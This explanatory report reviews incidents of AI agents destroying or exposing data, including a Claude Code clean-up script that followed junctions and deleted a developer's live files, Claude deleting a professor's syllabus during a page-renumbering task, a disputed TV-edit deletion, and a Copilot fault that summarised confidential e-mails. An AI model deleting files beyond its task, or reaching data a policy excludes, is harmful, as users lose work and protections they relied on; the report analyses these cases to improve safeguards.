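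In December 2026, Railway's *Backups* page still warned that wiping a volume deletes all backups. According to the page, the backups are "copy-on-write", and Railway charges only for data that a backup doesn't share with the volume or other backups. Such a system normally stores unchanged data only once, and each backup refers to it. Six daily backups of an unchanged salary table would appear as six entries in a menu but share one stored copy of the salaries. Such backups help after a bad edit but, like any copies on a single volume, are lost if the volume is lost.

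### A test copy that led back to the originals

In another case, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. The developer told it to copy the relevant files, work on the copies and leave the originals alone.

Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The last involved rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. The old mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to a folder somewhere else, in this case to the developer's live files. When the agent cleared out the old mirror, its clean-up script followed the junctions and deleted live files as well. It removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and 48,218 were the developer's live files.

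TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* explains that the agent's script had a safeguard for linked folders (junctions), but it protected only the junctions themselves, not the folders beneath them. Finding the real location of every file before deleting it would have avoided the mistake, as would running the script from an account that could delete files only inside the mirror.

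The script also deleted the project's earlier versions, which git normally keeps in a hidden folder inside the project. The index, which lists the files, survived, so git could still name thousands of files but could no longer recover their contents. The developer admitted to not properly using GitHub, which would have kept another copy on a different computer.

This account comes entirely from the developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online. If it is accurate, the agent mainly failed to understand how the copies were related. The instruction was clear and the agent seems to have tried to follow it, but part of the "copy" it was clearing out was the original. Nothing in the system stopped it from reaching the live files.

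A similar accident in November 2026 did much less harm because there was a copy elsewhere. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he came back from lunch to a message from Claude saying it had accidentally deleted his final syllabus for the autumn and a set of class notes from 2023. Claude suggested restoring them from Dropbox, an online storage service, and he did.

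Services like Dropbox copy changes between devices, so a deletion on one computer normally spreads to the others. They help after an accident because they also keep deleted files for a while. It also helped that the agent quickly admitted the deletion, since Baude could check a list of missing files against the disk. Claude blamed its own carelessness, but nobody can check an account of motives that way, and we can't tell from it whether Claude mistyped a path or misjudged which files were spare. The agent had a small editing job but had permission to delete files that the job didn't involve.

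### The lost television edit

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* because the finished edit had disappeared about a month before the premiere. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a claim by unnamed sources of the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that the production company, Mastiff, had let an AI agent into its server and that the agent had deleted the whole season.

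TV4 responded several times that day, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. It first said it knew nothing about AI being involved, and later that no AI agent had acted independently. By mid-afternoon it said its investigation had found human error at Mastiff and no AI involvement. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports the same finding.

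TV4 reached that conclusion quickly and has kept the details private, so it is open to doubt. But the only evidence against it is anonymous, so the incident shouldn't count as a known failure by an AI agent. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* blamed an agent while also reporting TV4's finding. The site's November article about Baude mentioned the incident again, saying an AI agent had reportedly caused it, but left out the denial.

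Whoever deleted the edit, the incident shows why keeping the source material isn't enough. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said that Mastiff's backup had failed but that the raw footage was safe. The editors could therefore make the season again, but they would have to repeat what *Aftonbladet*'s sources put at several hundred days of work. A finished edit is derived from the footage, but it also contains the editors' decisions about what to cut and how to order the rest. The footage can't replace the edit, just as a summary of pay by team can't replace payroll.csv. An agent told to keep "the season" safe should count copies of the edit separately from copies of the footage, and count a backup only if someone has restored from it.

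Nobody has published the rules for Mastiff's server or shown that an agent was there, so the case offers no evidence about how a rule was worded or what an agent understood. It shows only that the system didn't provide the spare copy people were relying on.

The confusion over who deleted the edit also shows why it is risky to count incidents from press reports. Databases can preserve early mistakes. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, describes the deletion of all backups and "significant data loss". It is dated 27 April, the day Crane announced the recovery. Anyone using the entry to count companies that permanently lost their backups would wrongly include PocketOS.

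Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't show how often agents destroy data, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without trouble. Press reports also skew towards severe cases, since people are more likely to publicise the loss of a whole database than of a file they restored in five minutes. Leaks are easier to miss than deletions, because a missing database stops a business, while a summary of a confidential e-mail looks like any other summary.

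### Labelled e-mail in Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot had a fault of this less visible kind in early 2026. A company can set a data loss prevention policy to keep e-mails labelled "Confidential" away from Copilot. According to *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, the affected type of policy covers any e-mail, Office document or PDF with the label. Microsoft acknowledged in a notice quoted by Windows Central that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled e-mails even where a company had such a policy.

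Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages in two folders, Sent Items and Drafts, despite their labels, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. Inboxes were unaffected. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft started deploying a fix in early February, according to Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised*.

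If Ana e-mails Ben a confidential salary proposal, one copy stays in her Sent Items and another arrives in his inbox, both with the same label. While the fault lasted, Copilot could have summarised Ana's copy but not Ben's. DIGIT points out that Copilot may also have reached incoming messages as part of the threads in those folders. If Ben's reply quoted the proposal, Copilot could have read the quoted text in his Sent Items while the policy still blocked the original in his inbox.

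The harm may have been limited. A Microsoft spokesperson quoted by the American radio station WFMD said that the content came from e-mails the user had written, stored in the user's own Drafts and Sent Items. Most summaries therefore probably went to people who already knew what the messages contained. The policy still failed, because it was meant to keep the text from a program. TechInformed notes that public copies of Microsoft's incident record don't give the number of customers or e-mails affected, or the date the fault began.

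This was purely a failure of enforcement. The rule covered every labelled copy, and the model's understanding made no difference because the software should have withheld the messages before the model saw them. Purview is designed to pass the label on to the summary, but that would not have been enough, because the policy was meant to stop Copilot from making a summary at all.

A company can test for gaps like this by putting a labelled message about an invented project in each mail folder, then asking Copilot about the project. The test has to include every folder, because testing only the inbox would have missed this gap.
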